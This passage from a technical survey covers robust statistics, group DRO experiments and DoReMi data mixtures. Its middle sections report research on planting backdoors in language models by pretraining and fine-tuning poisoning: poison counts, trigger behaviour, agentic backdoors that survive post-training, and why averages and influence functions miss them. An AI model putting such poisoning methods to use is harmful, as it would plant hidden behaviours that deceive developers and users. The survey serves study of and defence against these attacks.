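| Spam classification | 1% | 3% | 13.4–20.5% | 7.4% |
| Drug activity (mean squared error) | 10% | 1.23 | 1.51–2.33 | 1.42 |

Sever beat the alternatives on both tasks, though its error still more than doubled when 1% of the emails were bad. Limiting the effect of examples with high loss, as the Huber loss does, worked poorly. Together, outliers can shift the model so far that they have lower losses than the genuine data.

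*Faster Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Covariance Estimation* (2019) notes that the 2016 estimators were much slower than ordinary averaging and might not scale to very high dimensions. By then, a new algorithm could estimate a mean robustly in nearly the time it takes to compute an ordinary one, for a fixed $\varepsilon$. Sever's guarantee covers nonconvex losses, but the method retrains the model after every round of removals. Retraining a spam filter takes little compute, but repeated retraining would multiply the compute needed to pretrain a large language model.

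### A fixed number of documents

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant one during pretraining. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per parameter. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

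At every model size tested, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create the backdoor, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model, when it was trained on the usual amount of text, and 0.00016% for the largest. The models also acquired the backdoor at similar stages of training, after processing a similar number of poisoned documents.

Larger models learn more from each example, which could have offset the dilution of the poisoned documents. To check this, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and the number of poisoned documents still determined the outcome. The same was true when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack.

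### What an average leaves out

If the number of bad documents is fixed, $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the corpus grows, and every guarantee stated in terms of $\varepsilon$ gets stronger. At the 13-billion-parameter model's share of poison, the $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ error of a robust mean is about $0.0013\sigma$, ignoring constants. With a corpus 100 times larger, it would be $0.00013\sigma$. The error bound is smallest where the 250 documents are most diluted, but dilution did not stop them from working.

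A backdoor does not contradict the theorems, because they bound the average error under the clean distribution $P$, which almost never produces the trigger. If the trigger occurs in one request in ten million and the backdoor raises the loss on those requests by 10, the average loss rises by only 0.000001. Sever's guarantee has the same gap, because it concerns the gradient of the average clean loss. Nearly all the training documents that contain the trigger are corrupted, a share above the breakdown point of any estimator. A developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot compute that share.

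Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, derive a similar result exactly for a single artificial neuron. When a share $\pi$ of the training data is poisoned, accuracy on clean data changes only by order $\pi$. The attack succeeds if the trigger is strong enough, and the required strength scales as $\pi^{-1/4}$ when the neuron learns its own features. Reducing the share by a factor of 10,000 therefore requires a trigger only 10 times as strong. If the features stay almost fixed during training, the required strength scales as $\pi^{-1/2}$, and the trigger must be 100 times as strong for the same reduction.

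The share of corrupted training data affects a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained language models with different shares $\varepsilon$ of random corruption and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity approximately followed a power law $C\varepsilon^a$, where the exponent $a$ was not a whole number and varied with model size and training time.

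This is surprising, since a smooth loss would give $a = 2$, because the poison would shift the parameters by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, and near a minimum the loss rises with the square of the distance. Halder and colleagues show that clipping heavy-tailed data can produce other exponents, through the same trade-off as in Huber's choice of threshold. If clean values exceed $u$ with probability of order $u^{-q}$, clipping at $\tau$ discards part of the clean tail and shifts the average by about $\tau^{-(q-1)}$, while poison at the threshold shifts it by about $\varepsilon\tau$. The two shifts are equal at $\tau = \varepsilon^{-1/q}$, where each is $\varepsilon^{1-1/q}$. The excess risk is of the order of the square of this shift, $\varepsilon^{2-2/q}$.

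That exponent holds when data are plentiful relative to the number of parameters. If the ratio of parameters to examples stays fixed, the exponent becomes $q/(q+2)$ in the regression model. For $q = 4$ and 1% of the data poisoned, the excess risk is of order 0.001 in the first case and 0.046 in the second, ignoring constants. Applying these results to language models requires the further hypothesis that stopping training after a finite time acts like clipping.

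### Other behaviours and later stages of training

Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study by Souly and colleagues, says the finding covers only simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviours. The largest model in the study was far smaller than frontier models, and the study did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic post-training. Several papers from 2026 address some of these limitations.

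In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, *SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor in an agent's use of tools, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples acquired the backdoor reliably, even when nearly half of the data were poisoned, and reliable backdoors became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the number needed was several times higher than 250.

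Clean data can strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, and every prompt included the name Michael. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. Another copy, fine-tuned on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary lists from prompts without the name, answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael and never otherwise. In training sets of 30,000 examples, the effect peaked at 59% when 30% of the examples were poisoned and was absent when all of them were poisoned.

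Their explanation is that a model trained only on the poisoned lists cannot tell whether German goes with the name or with the task of continuing a list. It attributes German mostly to the task, so ordinary questions do not bring it out. Clean examples of the same task rule this out and leave the name as the explanation. In a simple regression model, the strength of the backdoor is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)},$$

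where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent the resistance to linking the behaviour with the task and with the trigger. With their illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, and with $q = 1$ and 5,000 poisoned examples, $L$ rises from 0.03 without clean data to 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples. With only 50 poisoned examples it stays near 0.03 however much clean data there is. Once clean data are abundant, the last term in the denominator vanishes and $L$ depends only on the number of poisoned examples, which fits the near-constant count in pretraining.

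The formula is incomplete, because a large enough set of poisoned examples sometimes planted the backdoor without any clean data. The language-model experiments were also limited to fine-tuning two small models. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which clean data did make poisoning less effective, including a backdoor in preference data that failed when less than about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned.

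Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining could still make an agent carry out a harmful action after full post-training on clean data. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus. With the more effective of two trigger types, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 13% of test prompts for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and on 93% for a 4-billion-parameter model. The average score on standard benchmarks after pretraining stayed within one point of the clean model's, so ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the attack.

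In a single run at 4 billion parameters, the weaker trigger worked on 20% of prompts. Reducing the poison to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus, cut the success rate to 1.4%. Complex behaviours may therefore need far more than 250 poisoned documents. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the corpus, because every model trained on the same amount of text.

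Larger models are not always more vulnerable to poisoned data after post-training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how far planted public comments shifted a model's preference between two named entities. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the shift, while one with 1.3 billion kept less than 15%.

### Tracing an output to its documents

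A developer who finds a bad behaviour may want to know which documents caused it. Influence functions, which in robust statistics measure how an estimate responds to a little extra weight on one data point, offer a way to estimate this without retraining. Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. For a training example $z$ and an output $z'$, the influence is

$$I(z, z') = \nabla \ell(\theta, z')^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell(\theta, z),$$

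where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Divided by the number of examples, it predicts how much the loss on $z'$ would rise if the developer removed $z$ and retrained. The right-hand part, $H^{-1}\nabla \ell(\theta, z)$, gives the direction in which the parameters would move, and the gradient for $z'$ converts that movement into a change in loss.

The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum, which rarely holds for neural networks. For a model with a billion parameters, $H$ would have $10^{18}$ entries. In 2023, Grosse and co-authors made the calculation feasible for large language models by approximating $H$ with smaller matrices for each layer, a method called EK-FAC. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that their work found high scores reflected surface features of the text more than its meaning. It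 also cites a 2025 study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents that supported a fact ranked among the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

To measure accuracy, Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, one with all the data and one without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. They then took test items that only the first model got right and checked what share of the ten most influential sentences contained that pattern or fact. The share was up to 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars" and at most 35% for facts. For reflexives such as "himself", it was at most 30% in the largest training set, though a keyword search found these perfectly.

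Some of the apparent errors may be real influences. For the models trained on Wikipedia, removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered accuracy on those facts by only about 3 percentage points, so other text must have helped the models answer.

Tracing a fact to its training documents is harder when the fact is repeated across many of them. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents each fact came from. With one document per fact, EK-FAC ranked the right document first 70% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, only 45% of them appeared among the top 50. Keyword search did well throughout because the invented facts contained distinctive words.

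Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to averaging over all the tokens in a document, when only a few of them express the fact. The usual loss makes this worse because its gradient contains the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. A token that the model predicts with 99% confidence therefore contributes only a hundredth of what it would without the factor. Removing this factor and averaging only the highest-scoring tokens raised the retrieval rate for correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

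They then tested the change on a separate set of real facts by deleting the highest-ranked documents and retraining. At the largest number of deletions, accuracy dropped by 46% with the new EK-FAC ranking, compared with 30% with the old one, so the new ranking was better at finding documents the model had relied on. Most of this gain came from the change in the loss.

These improvements don't solve two problems with tracing a backdoor. If hundreds of documents teach the same behaviour, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, so even an exact leave-one-out calculation can miss their joint effect. In the experiment with German answers, removing all the clean lists would have eliminated the behaviour, as would removing all the poisoned ones. The developer also needs an example of the bad output, so influence functions cannot find a backdoor whose trigger nobody has discovered.

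## Experiments on worst-group accuracy in classifiers

A classifier can fail on a group of examples even when nobody has tampered with its training data. If a misleading clue gives the right answer for most training examples, the model may rely on it and err on the few groups where the clue gives the wrong answer. These errors hardly affect average accuracy, so researchers also measure worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Group DRO should raise worst-group accuracy because it trains the model to minimize its loss on the worst mixture of predefined groups. The first experiments with neural networks showed large gains, but later ones, in which researchers tuned the ordinary baseline more carefully, mostly showed much smaller gains.

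### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Sagawa and colleagues used three data sets in which the label is correlated with an attribute that should not matter. In Waterbirds, the model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They made the images by pasting photographed birds onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the model has to recognize blond hair, which 24% of the women have but only 2% of the men. In MultiNLI, it has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The people who wrote the sentences tended to express contradictions with words such as "no" and "never", so 76% of the pairs with such a word are contradictions, compared with 30% of the rest.

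| Data set | Misleading clue | Groups | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 4 | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Gender | 4 | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Negation | 6 | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation |

Each group combines a label with a value of the attribute. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned the image network ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the early language model BERT on MultiNLI.

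### Regularization and early stopping

At standard settings, ERM correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group. Its average test accuracy was also high, at 97.3% on Waterbirds, but its worst-group test accuracy on that dataset was only 60.0%. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, with ERM before the slash and group DRO after it.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
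|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on the weights | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | no benefit |
| Early stopping | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |
| Best settings found for each method | 63.7 / 91.4 | 47.8 / 88.9 | 66.4 / 77.7 |

Sagawa and colleagues concluded that, without extra regularization, group DRO does no better than ERM, because a network that fits every training example has no loss left for group DRO to reduce. On the Waterbirds dataset, the network fits the 56 training images of waterbirds on land but generalizes poorly, misclassifying many new ones. Contrary to their conclusion, group DRO's worst-group accuracy on this dataset was 17 points higher than ERM's at standard settings.

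Regularization stops the network from fitting all the training data, so it has to trade accuracy on some groups for accuracy on others. The penalty had to be very strong, 10,000 times the usual value for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. Under this penalty, ERM fit the small groups poorly, and its training accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group dropped to 35.7%, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Most of that advantage carried over to new images, because a strong penalty also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy. Early stopping works in a similar way, and it helped on MultiNLI, where the strong penalty did not.

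The two middle rows of the table exaggerate the benefit of group DRO, because the same regularization that helps it makes ERM worse on the image datasets. The bottom row is a fairer comparison, with gains in worst-group accuracy of 28 points on Waterbirds, 41 on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell by 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4 points, respectively.

Part of the improvement came from an adjustment for group size. Even with the strong penalty, the smallest Waterbirds group had a gap of 15.4 points between training and test accuracy, compared with 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the training loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group. With $C = 2$, the best value they found for Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the smallest group and 0.03 to that of the largest. The opponent then gives small groups extra weight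 even when their training loss is low. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, but only from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. With $C = 4$, the small Waterbirds groups improved but the large ones got worse.

### Simpler uses of group labels

Group DRO uses the group label of every training example, which ERM does not, so its advantage could come from the labels rather than the minimax objective. To test this, Sagawa and colleagues trained without the minimax objective, on batches drawn equally from every group. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, which is most of group DRO's gain over ERM on both datasets. On MultiNLI it was 64.8%, slightly lower than with ERM.

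Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues ran a broader comparison in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021). For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of learning rate, weight decay and batch size, and picked the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Besides equal sampling, they tested subsampling, which discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds, this leaves 224 of the 4,795 images. They added CivilComments, a dataset in which a model has to recognize toxic online comments and the groups depend on whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion or gender.

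| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling of groups | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

The most striking change is in ERM's worst-group accuracy, which rises from 63.7% to 85.5% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 79.7% on CelebA. Against these higher baselines, group DRO's advantage shrinks from 28 points to less than 2 on Waterbirds, and from 41 to 7 on CelebA. Among the methods that use group labels in training, the differences were statistically significant only on MultiNLI. Subsampling was also much faster than group DRO, with a median of 5 minutes per pass over the data compared with 39.

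Group DRO's lead of 8.4 points on MultiNLI is harder to dismiss. Only about 7% of the training pairs contain a negation word, so the model has to learn other features to classify the rest. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for such a mild correlation. Subsampling discards about 96% of the pairs to remove it, whereas group DRO can adjust the weights gradually and use all the data.

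In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, worst-group accuracy depended more on having group labels for validation than on the training objective. When they chose settings by average accuracy, which requires no group labels, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ERM and 14.9 for group DRO. The two methods differed by only 7.0 points. A developer with a few group labels may therefore gain more by using them to choose among ERM models than by changing the loss.

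Another option is to use those labels to repair an ordinary model. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network by ERM on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appeared on its usual background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on test images with mixed backgrounds, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned what the birds look like, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

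Their remedy keeps the rest of the ERM network and fits a new last layer to a small data set with groups of equal size. Worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds (against 91.4% for group DRO), 88.3% on CelebA (88.9%), 74.7% on MultiNLI (77.7%) and 70.1% on CivilComments (69.9%). Group DRO again had a clear lead only on MultiNLI. The comparison slightly favours the repaired model, because it trains on validation examples that group DRO uses only for tuning. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to misleading clues.

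### Groups that are missing from training

Group DRO offers no guarantee for new groups, which often occur in practice. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested this harder case with DomainBed, a benchmark of seven image data sets, each containing several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. The study trained each method on all the domains but one, tested it on the one left out, and gave every method the same tuning budget. This involved training 45,900 networks.

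ERM had an average accuracy of 67.0% and group DRO 65.5%. None of the eight alternatives to ERM beat it by more than a point. Most of the gap between group DRO and ERM came from one data set, DomainNet, where group DRO scored 33.7% and ERM 41.2%. On the other six, group DRO averaged 70.9% and ERM 71.3%. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reports later figures from the benchmark's repository for the same six data sets, with group DRO at 70.1% and ERM at 70.9%. These results are good evidence that group DRO did not help with unseen domains, but they don't show how well it works on known groups, which it was designed for.

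*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) introduced a benchmark of distribution shifts that arise in real applications. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, summarize the results from DomainBed and WILDS as showing that, in most cases, none of the special methods improved on ERM. CivilComments, a part of WILDS with labeled training groups, is an exception. Group DRO beat even the well-tuned ERM of Idrissi and colleagues there by 8.6 points.

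ERM also kept improving. *ERM++* (2023) outperformed all the recent specialized methods on DomainBed through additional tuning alone. With a vision transformer, it beat plain ERM by 15% and matched a method that uses a large text encoder.

These comparisons date from 2019 to 2023, and ResNet-50 and BERT are tiny by the standards of current frontier models. Researchers still use DomainBed. On PACS, its data set of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 83.8% for ERM and 86.4% for a specialized method called SAGM, a lead of 2.6 points. ERM scored 85.7% in the original DomainBed study, so the baseline differs between the two papers by 1.9 points. These results don't show whether group DRO would beat well-tuned ERM on the large pretrained models of 2025 and 2026.

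### Divergence balls and the error rate

Theory explains some of the weak gains. A φ-divergence ball lets the opponent reweight individual examples, and classifiers are usually scored 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that with this 0–1 loss, the worst-case risk over the ball rises with the average error, so the classifier with the lowest average error is also the best in the worst case.

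To see why, let $R$ be the share of examples that a classifier gets wrong. The opponent can only do harm by moving weight from right answers to wrong ones. All wrong answers have the same loss, and $\phi$ is convex, so the cheapest way to do this is to raise all their weights by the same factor. How far the opponent can go depends on $R$ but not on which answers are wrong. For a χ² ball of radius $r$, the worst-case error is

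$$R + \sqrt{r\,R(1-R)}$$

until it reaches 1. This is the formula for the mean plus a variance penalty, and it always increases with $R$.

Suppose model A misclassifies every member of a group that makes up 5% of the data and no one else, while model B misclassifies 6% of every group. With $r = 0.1$, the worst-case error over the divergence ball is 11.9% for A and 13.5% for B, so A is better by that criterion. B is better under group DRO, because its worst group's error is 6%, compared with 100% for A. The theorem does not cover group DRO, since an opponent who raises a group's weight must raise it for the correctly classified members as well as the misclassified ones.

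The 0–1 loss is flat almost everywhere, so in practice developers train on a smooth substitute such as the logistic loss. For models with a single numerical output, Hu and colleagues showed that every stationary point (a point where the gradient is zero) of DRO over a φ-divergence ball is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss. The steeper loss gives examples with large errors more influence on the model, which is the opposite of Huber's approach. In classification, it generally still favours the classifier with the lowest ordinary error, but it is more sensitive to outliers.

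Their experiments fit this account. Linear classifiers trained with DRO over a Kullback–Leibler ball had a higher average error than those trained with ERM on all eight data sets. They also tested a version of DRO in which the opponent can reweight only whole classes. On a letter-recognition task, the worst-case error under changes in the class proportions was 36.6% for ERM, 34.7% for the first version of DRO and 22.5% for the class version. The ordinary error was 14.3% for ERM and 19.3% for the class version.

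The theorem has limited relevance to pretraining a language model, because the training loss is also a standard measure of performance, and a divergence ball can change which model is best by that measure. It does apply to benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong. Ranking versions of a model by their worst-case score over a φ-divergence ball around the benchmark's questions gives the same order as ranking them by average score, except that models whose worst-case error has reached 100% are tied.

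### Models that fit every example

Zhai and colleagues explain why reweighting can fail even when the groups have labels. Take a linear model with more parameters than training examples, and train it by gradient descent on squared error. Each example $i$ has a weight $q_{t,i}$ that may change from step to step, and the update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \sum_{i=1}^n q_{t,i}\,(\theta_t \cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i.$$

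ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO differ only in how they weight the training examples. Zhai and colleagues proved that if the inputs are linearly independent and the training loss goes to zero, all these methods converge to the same parameters from a given starting point.

The proof uses the fact that every step adds some multiple of each input $x_i$, so $\theta_t - \theta_0$ always stays in the subspace that the $n$ inputs span. Fitting all the examples imposes $n$ equations, and a point in the subspace has $n$ coordinates, so exactly one point solves them. The weights therefore affect the path and speed of training but not the solution it reaches.

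For example, let the inputs be $(1,0,1)$ with label 2 and $(0,1,0)$ with label 3. Gradient descent starting from zero keeps the parameters in the form $(a, b, a)$, and the only parameters of that form that fit both labels are $(1,3,1)$. Others, such as $(2,3,0)$, fit equally well, but gradient descent never reaches them. Giving one example 100 times the weight of the other only makes the model fit it sooner.

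Zhai and colleagues demonstrated the result on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. They trained a linear model with 784 parameters separately with ERM, with a weighting that gave the two digits equal total weight, and with group DRO. With all three methods, the training loss went to zero and the parameters converged to the same vector. A weak penalty on the distance from the initial parameters did not change this. With a penalty 100 times stronger, the training loss stayed above zero and the three methods produced different parameters.

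They also proved that a linear classifier trained on logistic loss ends up with the boundary that lies farthest from the nearest examples, however the examples are weighted. For very wide networks trained on squared error with a regularization penalty, they proved that if the training loss still falls below a small $\epsilon$, the predictions differ from those of unregularized ERM by at most the order of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Regularization can therefore help only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data, which is what Sagawa and colleagues observed.

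The theorem doesn't apply to subsampling, which removes examples and so changes both the subspace and the equations. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularization and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy fell by 10.3 points for group DRO but by only 1.5 points for subsampling.

The theorem describes real networks imperfectly. On Waterbirds at standard settings, both ERM and group DRO fitted every training image, yet ERM's worst-group accuracy was 60.0% and group DRO's was 76.9%. The results for wide networks assume that training barely changes the network's features, which may not hold for ResNet-50, and that training continues indefinitely. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge both limitations, but point out that the special methods did not outperform ERM on DomainBed and WILDS even with early stopping.

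The theorem does not cover language models in pretraining, for the more basic reason that their training loss does not go to zero. The same opening words can continue in many ways, so even a perfect model would be uncertain about the next token. The corpus is also too large to fit exactly. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model has far more predictions to make than parameters, whereas the theorem requires more parameters than predictions. Some error remains on every kind of text, and the weight given to each kind helps determine how much. Fine-tuning on a small data set comes much closer to meeting the theorem's assumptions. BERT reached 99.9% training accuracy even on the worst group of MultiNLI.

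If the theorem applies, the solution depends only on the training examples and the starting point. Zhai and colleagues therefore recommend improving robustness through data augmentation and through pretraining on large data sets, which developers of large models already do for other reasons.

### Group DRO as training on another mixture

When the loss stays above zero, group DRO can give a different model from ERM on the original data. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, showed that it is still closely related to ERM on a reweighted mixture of the groups. Let $R_k$ be the risk on group $k$, and let $\theta^*$ be a local minimum of the highest group risk. If the risks are differentiable, there are nonnegative weights $\lambda_k$ that sum to one and satisfy

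$$\sum_k \lambda_k \nabla R_k(\theta^*) = 0.$$

If no such weights existed, some small change in the parameters would lower every group's risk at once. This would also lower the highest risk, so $\theta^*$ could not be a minimum.

Without convexity, $\theta^*$ need not minimize the average loss on that mixture. Słowik and Bottou give an example in which two groups have losses close to $\tanh(1+w)$ and $\tanh(1-w)$. The higher of the two losses is smallest at $w = 0$, where both are 0.76. But the average loss on an equal mixture of the groups has a local maximum there and falls to 0.12 at $w = 2$. Ordinary training on the mixture would therefore move away from the DRO solution. Słowik and Bottou suspect that such cases are rare in large networks but say that this needs more evidence.

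The right mixture depends on how the developer compares the groups. Suppose one group's photographs come from a bad camera, so no model can achieve a loss below 2.0 on them, while the best possible loss on the other group is 0.3. One model has losses of 2.1 and 0.4, and another has losses of 2.0 and 1.9. Group DRO selects the second model because its worst-group loss is lower, even though its loss is only 0.1 lower on the bad photographs and 1.5 higher on the good ones.

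Słowik and Bottou recommend calibrating the groups by subtracting a constant $r_k$ from each risk:

$$\min_\theta \max_k \left\{ R_k(\theta) - r_k \right\}.$$

A natural choice for $r_k$ is the lowest risk a model can achieve when it trains on group $k$ alone. In the example, the first model exceeds $r_k$ by 0.1 on both groups, and the second by 0 on one and 1.6 on the other, so the first is better. This excess is Savage's regret, with groups in place of states of the world. Computing $r_k$ requires training one extra model per group.

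Słowik and Bottou proved that every local minimum of the average loss on some mixture of the groups is also a local minimum of a calibrated DRO problem, with $r_k$ set to group $k$'s risk at that minimum. Calibration can therefore justify almost any outcome, including the ordinary ERM solution, even if it neglects a minority. In their illustration with a linear classifier, ERM classified 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly, while DRO classified 83% and 82% correctly. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how accurate a model trained on each group alone could be and on what the developer considers acceptable. They advise developers to train a separate model for each group first. If those models do poorly, the remedy is better data or a better model rather than DRO.

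These results do not require convexity or any assumption about the size of the network. They are trivial if a model fits every group perfectly, because all the gradients are then zero and any mixture works. The mixture matters in language model pretraining because the model still has nonzero loss on every domain. DoReMi's excess loss is a calibrated risk in which $r_k$ is the loss of a reference model on domain $k$.

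## Experiments on pretraining data mixtures

A pretraining corpus combines domains such as web pages, code, books and scientific papers, and developers must decide how heavily to sample each one. The Pile, a public corpus with 22 domains, has default weights that its creators chose largely by intuition. Developers can instead use group DRO to choose the weights without knowing which tasks the model will later perform. They treat the domains as groups and use the opponent's weights as the data mixture.

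### Why raw loss favours noise

Without an adjustment, this procedure picks the noisiest text. The expected loss on domain $k$ has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_k}[-\log p_\theta(x)] = H(P_k) + \text{KL}(P_k \,\|\, p_\theta).$$

The entropy $H(P_k)$ measures how unpredictable the text is, and training can reduce only the second part of the loss. Suppose chat logs have an entropy of 3.5 per token and a model's loss on them is 3.6, while code has an entropy of 1.0 and a loss of 1.6. An opponent who maximizes raw loss puts all the weight on the chat logs, where the model can improve by at most 0.1, and none on the code, where it could improve by 0.6. Xie's blog post *DoReMi*, about the method of that name, gives this reason for avoiding raw loss.

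*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019) had already proposed subtracting a baseline from the loss on each topic. If the baseline equals the topic's entropy, only the reducible part remains. The baseline in that work came from a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, replaced it with a neural network of the same size and design as the model in training. Their objective is

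$$\min_\theta \max_\alpha \sum_k \alpha_k \left[ R_k(\theta) - R_k(\theta_{\text{ref}}) \right],$$

where the weights $\alpha_k$ sum to one and the bracket is the excess loss on domain $k$. If the reference model's losses are 3.55 on the chat logs and 1.2 on the code, the excess losses are 0.05 and 0.4, and the opponent now prefers the code.

The excess loss is the calibrated risk that Słowik and Bottou recommend, except that it uses a single reference model instead of one per group. This requires training fewer models, but the single model may learn some domain badly. Its loss there is then too high, so the excess loss comes out too small and the domain gets too little weight.

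### How DoReMi works

DoReMi has four steps:

1. Train a small reference model in the ordinary way on an initial mixture.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size with group DRO, but multiply each domain's weight by $e^{\eta\lambda_k}$, where $\lambda_k$ is its excess loss instead of its raw loss.
3. Average the weights over all the steps.
4. Train the large model in the ordinary way on data sampled with the averaged weights.

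The proxy is the only model that trains on a worst-case objective, and the developer discards it.

Xie and colleagues depart from the theory in two ways. First, they set $\eta = 1$ without much tuning. For 22 domains, 200,000 steps and losses between 0 and 1, the regret bound for Hedge is lowest at $\eta = 0.011$, about 90 times smaller. With $\eta = 1$, the excess losses of 0.05 and 0.4 would move the code's weight from 0.50 to 0.85 in five steps. Second, they replace each token's excess loss with zero if it is negative. If the proxy is worse than the reference by 0.5 on half the tokens and better by 0.5 on the rest, its true excess loss is zero, but the clipped average is 0.25. Domains where the two models' losses differ a lot on individual tokens can therefore gain weight even if the proxy's average loss is no higher than the reference's.

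### Results at 8 billion parameters

Xie and colleagues ran the procedure on The Pile with reference and proxy models of 280 million parameters, then used the resulting weights to train a model with 8 billion parameters on about 105 billion tokens. Its average accuracy on five tasks, with one worked example in each prompt, was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of a model of the same size trained with The Pile's default weights. The DoReMi model reached the other model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% as much compute as training the large one.

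The share of general web text rose from 11% to 61%, while arXiv papers fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. Perplexity still improved on all 22 domains, including arXiv. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples to learn very predictable text and can learn little from very unpredictable text, so both can be given less weight with little harm, while what it learns from the text in between carries over to other domains. A mixture that improves every domain also improves the average, so a search for the lowest average loss might have found a similar mixture, and this result doesn't show that the minimax objective was necessary.

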